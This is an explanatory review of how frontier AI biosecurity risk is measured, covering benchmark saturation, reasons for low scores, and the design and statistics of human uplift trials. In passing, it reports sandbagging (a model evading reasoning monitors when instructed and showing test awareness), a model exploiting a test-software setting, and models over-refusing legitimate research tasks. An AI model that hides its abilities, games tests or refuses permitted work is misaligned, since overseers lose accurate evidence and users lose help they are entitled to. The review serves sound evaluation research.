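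Batalis wants readers to treat each evaluation as an experiment and ask what it measured and what claims that supports. For example, a test may measure whether a model can find an error that someone inserted into a protocol. It does not measure whether the model can help a user whose experiment has failed, though the two abilities may overlap. Batalis does not mean this as a criticism of the tests, since no laboratory experiment answers every question either. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist at the University of Virginia, is also mainly about the gap between what these evaluations measure and an estimate of real risk.

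SecureBio acknowledges nearly all of these problems, including questions leaking into training data and a poorly understood link between scores and potential harm. It also warns that a model's usefulness may not rise smoothly with its score. Coding agents spread rapidly once they became good enough for many everyday programming jobs, and nobody knows whether biology has a similar threshold or what score would correspond to it. A three-point gain on the VCT could therefore matter a great deal or not at all.

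The two sides disagree mainly about how much to act on evidence of this quality, and they are closer on that than they sound. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule that out either. That seems the right way to read high scores. High scores remove one reason for confidence, that models don't know enough to help, but they don't show that the help works, which is why Zhang and colleagues ran their study of novices.

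SecureBio proposes narrowing the gap by recording how participants in a laboratory study use a model. Researchers could then see where the model's advice failed and check whether newer models still fail on test questions about the same step. Similarly, once vaccine researchers know that certain antibodies go with protection, they can measure those antibodies, which are quicker to study than infections. If the approach works, a few expensive studies could calibrate many cheap tests. But calibration requires studies that find clear differences in success, and SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial so far, by Hong and colleagues, large enough to count.

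### What evaluators lose when every model passes

A test is saturated when leading models get nearly everything right. Ho and Berg found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of risky biology were saturated. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on these tests, but by mid-2025 they clearly exceeded the experts and were approaching perfect scores. Of the three tests that companies used most, LAB-Bench and WMDP (a set of questions on hazardous knowledge) were largely saturated, but the VCT was not.

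When every new model passes a test, evaluators first lose the ability to rule a model out, because a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. They also lose the ability to measure progress. A model that scores 97% may be only slightly better than one that scores 95%, or it may be far better at problems the test doesn't contain. Differences near the top of the scale may also come from mistakes in the answer key or badly worded questions.

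Questions go out of date at different rates, so an average score can hide the ones that are still useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The study found that many tasks were no longer informative about current models, but others still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. A two-point rise in the total score could therefore be more worrying than it looks if the model gained those points on the hardest questions.

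Developers respond by writing harder tests. SecureBio argues that this preserves a continuous record as long as some models are tested on both the old test and the new one. But each test is in use for less time, so researchers learn less about what it measures before they replace it. Harder tests have also moved towards prediction and design, where it is difficult to decide what score should cause concern. OpenAI set its provisional threshold for one test, on how viruses that infect bacteria evolve, partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It retired another test, on designing DNA sequences, partly because the answer key came from a second AI model and not from laboratory experiments. Astra could have scored higher by getting better at biology or by learning to copy the other model's mistakes.

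### Four explanations for a low score

Another test that OpenAI retired shows how hard a low score can be to interpret. On each question, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would attach to a target. Exactly one was right, though OpenAI did not tell the model that. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 30%. Astra scored 0.0%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%.

A model that knew nothing and named one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time, so a score of zero may not mean complete inability. Astra may have been naming several proteins, or none, because it didn't know how many to look for. Its score would then partly reflect how it approached the question. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of proteins from the name of a setting in the test software. A model that noticed this could have scored higher without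 knowing any more biology.

A model can score low on a test because it lacks the ability, refuses, or is deliberately underperforming, or because the testers didn't elicit its best performance. Different comparisons help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Useful comparison | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The same model with and without its safeguards | The score rises sharply without them |
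| Weak elicitation | The same model with better tools, more time to reason or extra training | The score keeps rising with effort |
| Deliberate underperformance | Sensitive questions and harmless ones that need the same skill | The model does much worse on the sensitive ones |
| Inability | All of these | The score stays low throughout |

Developers can check whether refusals explain a low score by testing a helpful-only version, which is the same model without its trained refusals. Astra's helpful-only version also scored 0.0% on the protein test, so refusals probably don't explain that score. On the test about viruses that infect bacteria, lower scores are better and OpenAI's mark was 9.40. Astra scored 13.13 and the helpful-only version scored 12.58, so removing refusals closed only about a seventh of the gap to OpenAI's mark.

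Safeguards sometimes account for the whole result. One SecureBio test asks models to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With its normal safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request, while a version without them scored 69.8%. An early version with only the outside filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request. All these versions shared the same underlying model, so the differences come from safeguards, not knowledge. The refusals are therefore good evidence of what an ordinary user can get from the model, but they don't show what it is capable of.

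Evaluators often leave out the questions a model refuses, but those questions may be harder or easier than the ones it answers. SecureBio found that the older Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test, but only on the questions Claude answered, and it had refused more than 90% of the test's questions. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right. Its score is 7% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if they are left out. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97%.

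Refusals are also a poor guide to how dangerous a question is. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave 16 combinations of models and supporting software 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a less random pattern, in which cautious models made most of their mistakes on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. When Turner asked for help checking the facts in a review of biosecurity research, nearly every model refused.

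GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task and then supplied part of the answer. On several tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it had not refused. Counting refusals without reading the answers would have made the model look safer than it was.

**Weak elicitation.** SecureBio says test scores are usually lower bounds, because a motivated user may find better tools or instructions than the testers did, or train the model further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. Both can be right, because testing at maximum effort gives a ceiling for the released product across its settings, but someone who can modify the model may still do better. Readers usually can't judge how hard the testers tried, since the 2025 comparison of developers' reports also found that none was strong on listing elicitation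 conditions.

The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, including to remove refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with its gpt-oss models before it released them. OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity. That version still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

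A low score after such an effort is much stronger evidence than a low score on an ordinary run. But the result is reassuring only if o3 was safe, and o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High partly on the kind of evidence that is in dispute. The study also compared gpt-oss with the open models of 2025, so its conclusion doesn't apply to later, stronger ones.

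**Deliberate underperformance.** A model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected by the systems that read its written reasoning when instructed to evade them. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it chose to on the biology tests. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and was better at evading this monitoring in some experiments. Mowshowitz therefore worries about sandbagging on the biology tests, but mainly as a general danger rather than because of the scores.

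The scores give little support to the suspicion that the model is hiding its abilities. We would also expect small drops on some tests from ordinary differences between two versions of a model. A model concealing its knowledge of virology would also be unlikely to get one of the highest scores ever recorded on the VCT. But it could be hiding only its most dangerous abilities, in which case a high VCT score would not be reassuring. Comparing scores on sensitive and harmless questions can help, but only if the questions require the same skill and the model can't easily tell them apart. Extra training can also reveal hidden ability, though it may be hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the training.

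Developers could cause the same problem. SecureBio points out that as scores begin to determine which safeguards a company needs, the company has an incentive to suppress its model's performance on the test while the model's ability continues to grow. Outside testers with access to several versions of a model make this suppression harder, especially if they keep their questions private.

Poor results are the strongest evidence that a model lacks a capability when it has no safeguards, testers have made a serious effort to elicit the capability, and the model does badly on several different tasks. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to see whether a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra would suggest new biological threats. They reported that it was weak at this and struggled to combine known ideas into anything novel. Because this version had its safeguards removed, refusal is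 an unlikely explanation. However, the experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge in the early stages of looking for ideas. Their finding is some evidence against novice uplift in inventing threats, but much weaker evidence about what a specialist could get from the same model with weeks of detailed questioning.

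## How are human uplift studies designed, and what can each design detect?

Human uplift studies measure uplift directly, by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. Researchers first have to decide who takes part, what the control group may use, whether the model keeps its safeguards, what the task is, how long it lasts, how graders work, which result counts, and how many people to recruit. Most published uplift studies in biology are too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect.

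### Participants and the comparison baseline

Researchers often recruit novices because developers worry a great deal about them. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners from most of their study because they could not act on a model's instructions. They also excluded trained people, partly because they thought existing expertise would inflate the measured effect. That argument is weak, because random assignment balances existing ability across the groups. A better reason to exclude trained people is that studies of them answer a different question. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and troubleshooting help than entirely new competence. A study of specialists should therefore measure time and quality as well as success.

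Participants also differ from attackers in motivation. Most of the people who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. A determined attacker would probably get more out of both the model and the internet, so stronger motivation could raise or lower measured uplift.

Control groups can usually use the internet, but search engines now show AI-written answers. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a search view without Google's AI summaries. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. Comparing against a fixed baseline captures the total effect of AI since that year, and the measured uplift doesn't shrink as older models improve. However, this comparison can't show what a new release adds to the models people already have.

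### Safeguards, task and time

As with test scores, a finding of no uplift with safeguards on is weak evidence about the model's ability, because the model may have refused to help. But refusals are not always a large obstacle. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used commercial models, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards.

The task can be a set of questions, a written plan or laboratory work. It must be hard enough that most of the control group fail and easy enough that some people with the model succeed. Romero-Severson and colleagues found their own laboratory task too easy, and suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

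Published studies have given participants from five hours for a written plan to eight weeks for a set of laboratory tasks, whereas an attacker might have many months. A short time limit could exaggerate uplift if the model mainly saves time, because the control group would eventually catch up. It could also hide uplift if people need time to learn how to use the model. Zhang and colleagues recorded answers at intervals for up to 13 hours. On most task sets, people with models kept improving while the control group hardly changed, so a shorter study of those tasks would have found less uplift.

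### Grading and the primary outcome

Graders who know which plans had a model's help may score them differently, so researchers try to conceal it. Gupta and colleagues had staff check each plan and remove phrases such as "the LLM told me". Concealment is hard to achieve completely. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often set out their reasoning as a list. A grader could recognise that style and reward its polish, or mark it down. (A later section covers the other difficulties of expert grading.)

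Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, since nobody has devised a placebo for one. People in the control group may give up sooner because they think they have the worse tools. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two models under false names, but then the study no longer has an internet-only group.

Before the study starts, researchers should also name a primary outcome, the one result that will decide the question. Suppose graders count how many errors in each plan would guarantee failure, and a model reduces the average from eight to four, but every plan in both groups would still fail. The study finds large uplift if the primary outcome is the number of these errors, but none if it is the number of workable plans. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore reach either conclusion.

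### Statistical power

Researchers call a difference statistically significant at the 5% level if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

A study's power depends on how many people take part and how large the effect is. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone. The table shows how many people a study needs for 80% power.

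| True success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 435 |
| 20% | 76 |
| 40% | 22 |

Doubling the success rate on a dangerous task could matter a great deal, but detecting it takes 870 participants. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a 153-person trial and calls it the largest of its kind. That trial, which the next section examines, had about enough participants to detect the effect in the middle row.

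The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues had only ten participants. Five were randomly given ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. The three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to make a human protein. Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about half the time. But suppose the model really did triple the success rate, from 20% to 60%. Using Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the model had no effect.

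Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. With five people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 80 percentage points, such as four successes against none. If the true difference is 40 points, every significant result will be at least double the true difference.

People who failed could try the task again. After two attempts, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper describes one further success in the control group, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

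Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal significance testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend instead recording in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model, and dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. This is good advice for a small study, which can show how a model misleads people even if it can't measure how often. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. But variation between people is usually a reason to recruit more of them, and a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs at least a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

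A confidence interval gives the estimated uplift along with its uncertainty. Suppose evaluators decide in advance that doubling the success rate would be dangerous. An interval for the risk ratio from 0.8 to 1.5 would rule out a doubling, and an interval from 2.5 to 6 would indicate that the success rate more than doubled. An interval from 0.5 to 5 would leave it unclear whether the uplift is dangerous, although a report might describe the result as "no significant uplift".

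### RAND, OpenAI and multiple comparisons

The first well-known trials, both published in 2024, found no significant uplift. In the RAND Corporation's trial, led by Christopher Mouton, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, assigned at random. Experts then rated how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report that the trial had 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 64% of the time. This is not the probability that the models had no effect. Fifteen teams were far too few to rule out a moderate effect.

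The models also dated from the summer of 2023, and their safeguards sometimes made them refuse requests. The result is reasonable evidence that those models did not transform attack planning, but almost no evidence about models released since.

OpenAI's study was larger, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 biology students. *Uplift*, a short account published on Substack, reports that half the participants had only the internet and half also had a version of GPT-4 that would answer direct questions about pathogens. Graders scored their plans for accuracy, completeness and innovation, among other measures. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI concluded that the model provided "at most a mild uplift", because the gains were not statistically significant.

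That verdict involved a correction for multiple comparisons. A study that compares five measures in two groups makes ten comparisons. If the model has no effect and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With ten, each result must be significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%.

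The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. A comparison between two groups of 25 has about 80% power to find a gain of 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. Correcting for ten comparisons lowers that power to a little under 50%, so the study is about as likely to miss the effect as to find it.

Critics thought the Bonferroni correction was the wrong trade-off for a safety study, where missing real uplift may do far more harm than a false alarm. It is also stricter than necessary when measures rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do. Both objections are fair, but without the correction, anyone who looked at enough measures could find apparent uplift from a useless model by chance. Naming one primary outcome in advance avoids most of the problem, because a single comparison needs no correction.

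Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, reanalysed the data and found the result much more worrying. On one task, formulating a pathogen, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with one of 25 without it. Marcus argued that even one team building something as deadly as COVID would be very serious.

The fourfold difference depends on five people. By Fisher's test, a gap this large would occur by chance about 35% of the time, even without any correction, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is 0.5 to 33. Marcus also singled out this task after OpenAI had published the results. Success meant a good written answer, not a pathogen. His reanalysis therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 helped, but it does show that OpenAI's data could not rule out a large effect on the part of the work he thought most dangerous. Readers would not guess this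 from the phrase "at most a mild uplift".

### Novices who do worse than their models

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people in two cohorts and used a different design for each. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and working with only the internet. Because the study compared each person with themselves, differences in ability mattered less, though people could use what they learned from a model on a later question. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each was assigned to one condition and usually did one long task.

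The headline figure, 4.16 times, is a ratio of odds. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so people with models were right about 3.4 times as often. Some of the individual results were striking:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
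| Molecular biology test | Lower than with models | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No comparison |

Models did not help on the long virology task, possibly because every participant had received the scientific paper that explained how to do it. The task then only required reading the paper, which the internet-only group could also do. Giving the control group better materials can remove measured uplift even when the model is unchanged.

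On most task sets, the best model alone beat novices with models. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices with models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The main test on which novices with models beat the best model alone was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where they scored 27.8% and the model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add value on open-ended problems, but some participants had found questions from this test online, which may be a simpler explanation for the gap.

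A human study measures what particular people manage to get from a model. They may ignore correct answers or ask poor questions, so the result isn't an upper limit on what the model can contribute. For work at a computer, an attacker could let the model do the task, but laboratory work still needs a person.

### Anthropic's trials with novices and specialists

Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some of them using models with the safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Gupta and colleagues list the gains as 2.53 times for Opus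 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic called these results an important update to the earlier null result on attack planning. Better models probably explain much of the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways, since RAND's used teams and its models had safeguards. Groups of eight to ten also leave the exact ratios very uncertain.

By 2026, Anthropic was mainly testing people with doctorates, because its remaining question was whether models could replace rare expertise. In the main trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with no weapons experience 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, using a published method. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

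| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Participants with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six controls, who had only the internet. This is evidence that the model improves specialists' written work. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. The model fell well short of that standard, although a reader who saw only the significant difference might think it had met it.

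As in the novice study, the people who used Mythos Preview did no better on average than the model alone. Opus 4.6 also seemed less helpful than the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that trial conditions may explain some differences, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three days. With about ten people in each group, chance could explain the rest.

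For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran a trial on new chemical agents that compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. In a trial of this size, a standard rank test finds a significant difference only if the model user did better in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings of a model user with a member of the control group. A trial this small can detect an overwhelming advantage but is nearly useless for ruling out a moderate one.

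Some of Anthropic's exercises had no control group. In another Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists all used the model to write plans for a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This is useful evidence that the model's help was not enough for these biologists to produce a workable plan in 16 hours. But graders could judge whether the model improved the plans at all only by estimating what the same people would have written without it.

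A more unusual design compared generalists with specialists when both had Mythos 5. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had eliminated the specialists' advantage.

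When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better. Graders still could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are consistent with the model narrowing the gap in expertise, but no teams did the task without a model, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been. The ranking also changed between the two exercises, which shows that five or six teams are too few to establish much.

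The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, encourages Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations and to work with third parties.

### Another model as the baseline

Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. To test whether the release would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download, it compared Beam with another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and had no internet-only group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 20 participants without scientific training, ten with each model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only their assigned model. Reflection concealed the models' names.

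The group with Beam averaged 0.4 points and the group with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, but most of that difference came from one participant. This person scored 56 with Kimi K3, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The zeros partly support this, because a participant who scored zero showed no measurable uplift. But one or two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of 40% or more, and one person made substantial progress with Kimi K3. The participants also had less scientific background than Gupta and colleagues require for most of their study, so their low scores may not generalize to biology students.

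Refusals could also explain part of the difference. On SecureBio's test of high-risk requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the version of Beam in the trial refused as often, its users may have scored lower because of refusals rather than because the model lacked the knowledge to help. That explanation would be less reassuring, since users can train an open-weight model not to refuse.

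A study that compares a new model only with an older one can miss large uplift over the internet. If both models provide similarly large uplift, the developer could accurately report that its release adds nothing, even though both are dangerous. Small additions can also accumulate. If each of ten releases improves on the last by 10%, none looks important against its predecessor, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as helpful as the original baseline. Studies therefore need both an internet-only group and an older model to measure the total uplift and the amount a release adds.

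A model baseline works better when everyone can do the task and researchers measure speed. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot outside biology by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every participant can contribute a measure of progress, so researchers learn more from each person than they would in a study where nearly everyone scores zero. The same approach might suit studies of biology specialists, who can often finish a task without help.

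### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed a way of turning a human study into a yes-or-no decision about uplift. They tested it on an unreleased model with 527 participants, far more than any of the trials above. Each participant planned an attack in one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. They worked in three groups of roughly 45 people per area:

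- The crossover group planned for six hours with only the internet, then returned on another day to revise their plans for four hours with the model.
- The control group planned for six hours with only the internet.
- The treatment group planned for six hours with the model.

This design gives two estimates. Generative uplift is the difference between plans made from scratch with and without the model. Revisionist uplift is the difference between the crossover group's revised plans and their original ones.

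Expert graders scored several parts of each plan on several measures, without knowing who had used the model. The framework finds material uplift if at least one measure passes all of these tests for both generative and revisionist uplift:

- The improvement is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range, such as ten points on a scale from 0 to 100.

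Requiring a minimum effect size is an improvement on requiring significance alone, because a difference can be statistically significant in a large enough study and still be too small to matter. The full framework also requires that at least 10% of the model's help reach expert level, that more than 70% of the participants with the model receive technical instruction from it, and that graders' estimates of success exceed rates based on past attacks.

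| Area | Material uplift | Help rated expert level or better | Main improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | Operational parts of revised plans |
| Biological | No | 19% | None that counted as material |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Technical quality of plans made from scratch |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | None that counted as material |

The chemical result shows why model quality and uplift need separate tests. Graders rated the model's help highly, slightly more often than in the radiological area, but that help did not make people's plans technically better than those made with the internet. An evaluator who looked only at answer quality would have expected uplift in both areas.

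The revisionist comparison has a serious flaw, because no group revised its plans without the model. People usually improve a plan when they return to it with four more hours and a fresh mind, so some or all of the crossover group's improvement could have come from the extra time. Bringing the control group back for a second day with only the internet would have separated this effect from the model's. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, so the rule still offers some protection against a false alarm.

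The same rule makes it easier to miss real uplift. A model that greatly helped people plan from scratch but did nothing for existing plans would not count, although many safety policies focus on novices who start from nothing. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions in at least one area. Even if a study has 80% power for each comparison, it has only 64% power to detect both when the results are independent.

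Even a study of 527 people has fairly small groups once participants are divided by area and condition. A comparison of 45 people with 90 has 80% power to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Correcting for 20 comparisons raises that threshold to about 0.7 standard deviations. The biological result is therefore good evidence against a large improvement in novices' written plans from this model, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study also can't show whether the radiological improvement would have persisted when people worked with real materials.

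### What each design can rule in or out

No published trial appears to have measured how much a model helps trained specialists working in a laboratory. The laboratory studies recruited novices, and the studies of specialists assessed written work. This gap matters because specialists already have the practical skills that novices lack and may be the first to gain a dangerous advantage from a model.

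| Design | Example | What it can rule in | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pilot with a few novices | Romero-Severson and colleagues, 10 people | Only an enormous effect | Almost nothing |
| Computer tasks, internet baseline | Zhang and colleagues, 57 people | Better answers on the tasks tested | Large gains on those tasks, but not gains in a laboratory |
| Small planning trial, internet baseline | Anthropic, groups of 3 to 12 | Large improvements in written plans | Very large improvements only |
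| Exercise in which everyone has the model | Anthropic's team exercises | That some people can reach a given standard with the model | That the model reliably brings such people to that standard, if most of them fail |
| Comparison with another model | *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 people | A large advantage over that model | A large added risk, if the groups are big enough, but not uplift over the internet |
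| Large planning trial with a fixed decision rule | Gupta and colleagues, 527 people | Better written plans in graders' opinion | Large improvements in written plans, but not small ones |
| Laboratory trial with specialists | None published | Practical expert uplift | Practical expert uplift above a chosen size, with enough people |

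## Why did the largest laboratory trial find no significant effect?

The best evidence on practical uplift for novices comes from the 153-person trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI models than without them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that some readers thought this confirmed that tacit knowledge is important, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not yet good enough to help.

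The trial largely rules out the big practical gain that experts had predicted from those models. It can't rule out a smaller one, and a later analysis suggests that some participants failed because the models gave them bad advice.

### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group reported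 occasionally using AI anyway, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid) and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find or build.

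Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from an expert.

The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model, because two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over. Hong and colleagues had registered success at all three core tasks as the primary outcome before the trial began. They later lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little of one material to reach the original mark, but they did this before learning which group each participant was in.

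### Results by task

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

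The last row shows the primary outcome, which only nine people achieved, five in the internet group and four in the model group. The model group would have needed 13 successes to reach statistical significance, more than two and a half times the internet group's success rate.

Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four participants would have managed both, but at least nine did. These were probably unusually capable novices, who were assigned to each group by chance. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

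The cell culture results are the strongest sign that the models helped. The success rate was nearly 14 percentage points higher with models than without, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and that difference was significant.

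There are reasons to discount the cell-culture result a little. Some people dropped out after random assignment, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks individually as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, which left about a 19% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. They also used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The result is still probably real, since success rates, speed and the number of attempts all favoured the models, but it is weaker evidence than a significant primary outcome would have been.

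Hong and colleagues also divided every task except micropipetting into smaller steps, 22 in all. A larger share of the model group than of the control group completed each step except the last step of cloning. These results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

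To get a single estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from an assumed range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The probability of any benefit was about 86%.

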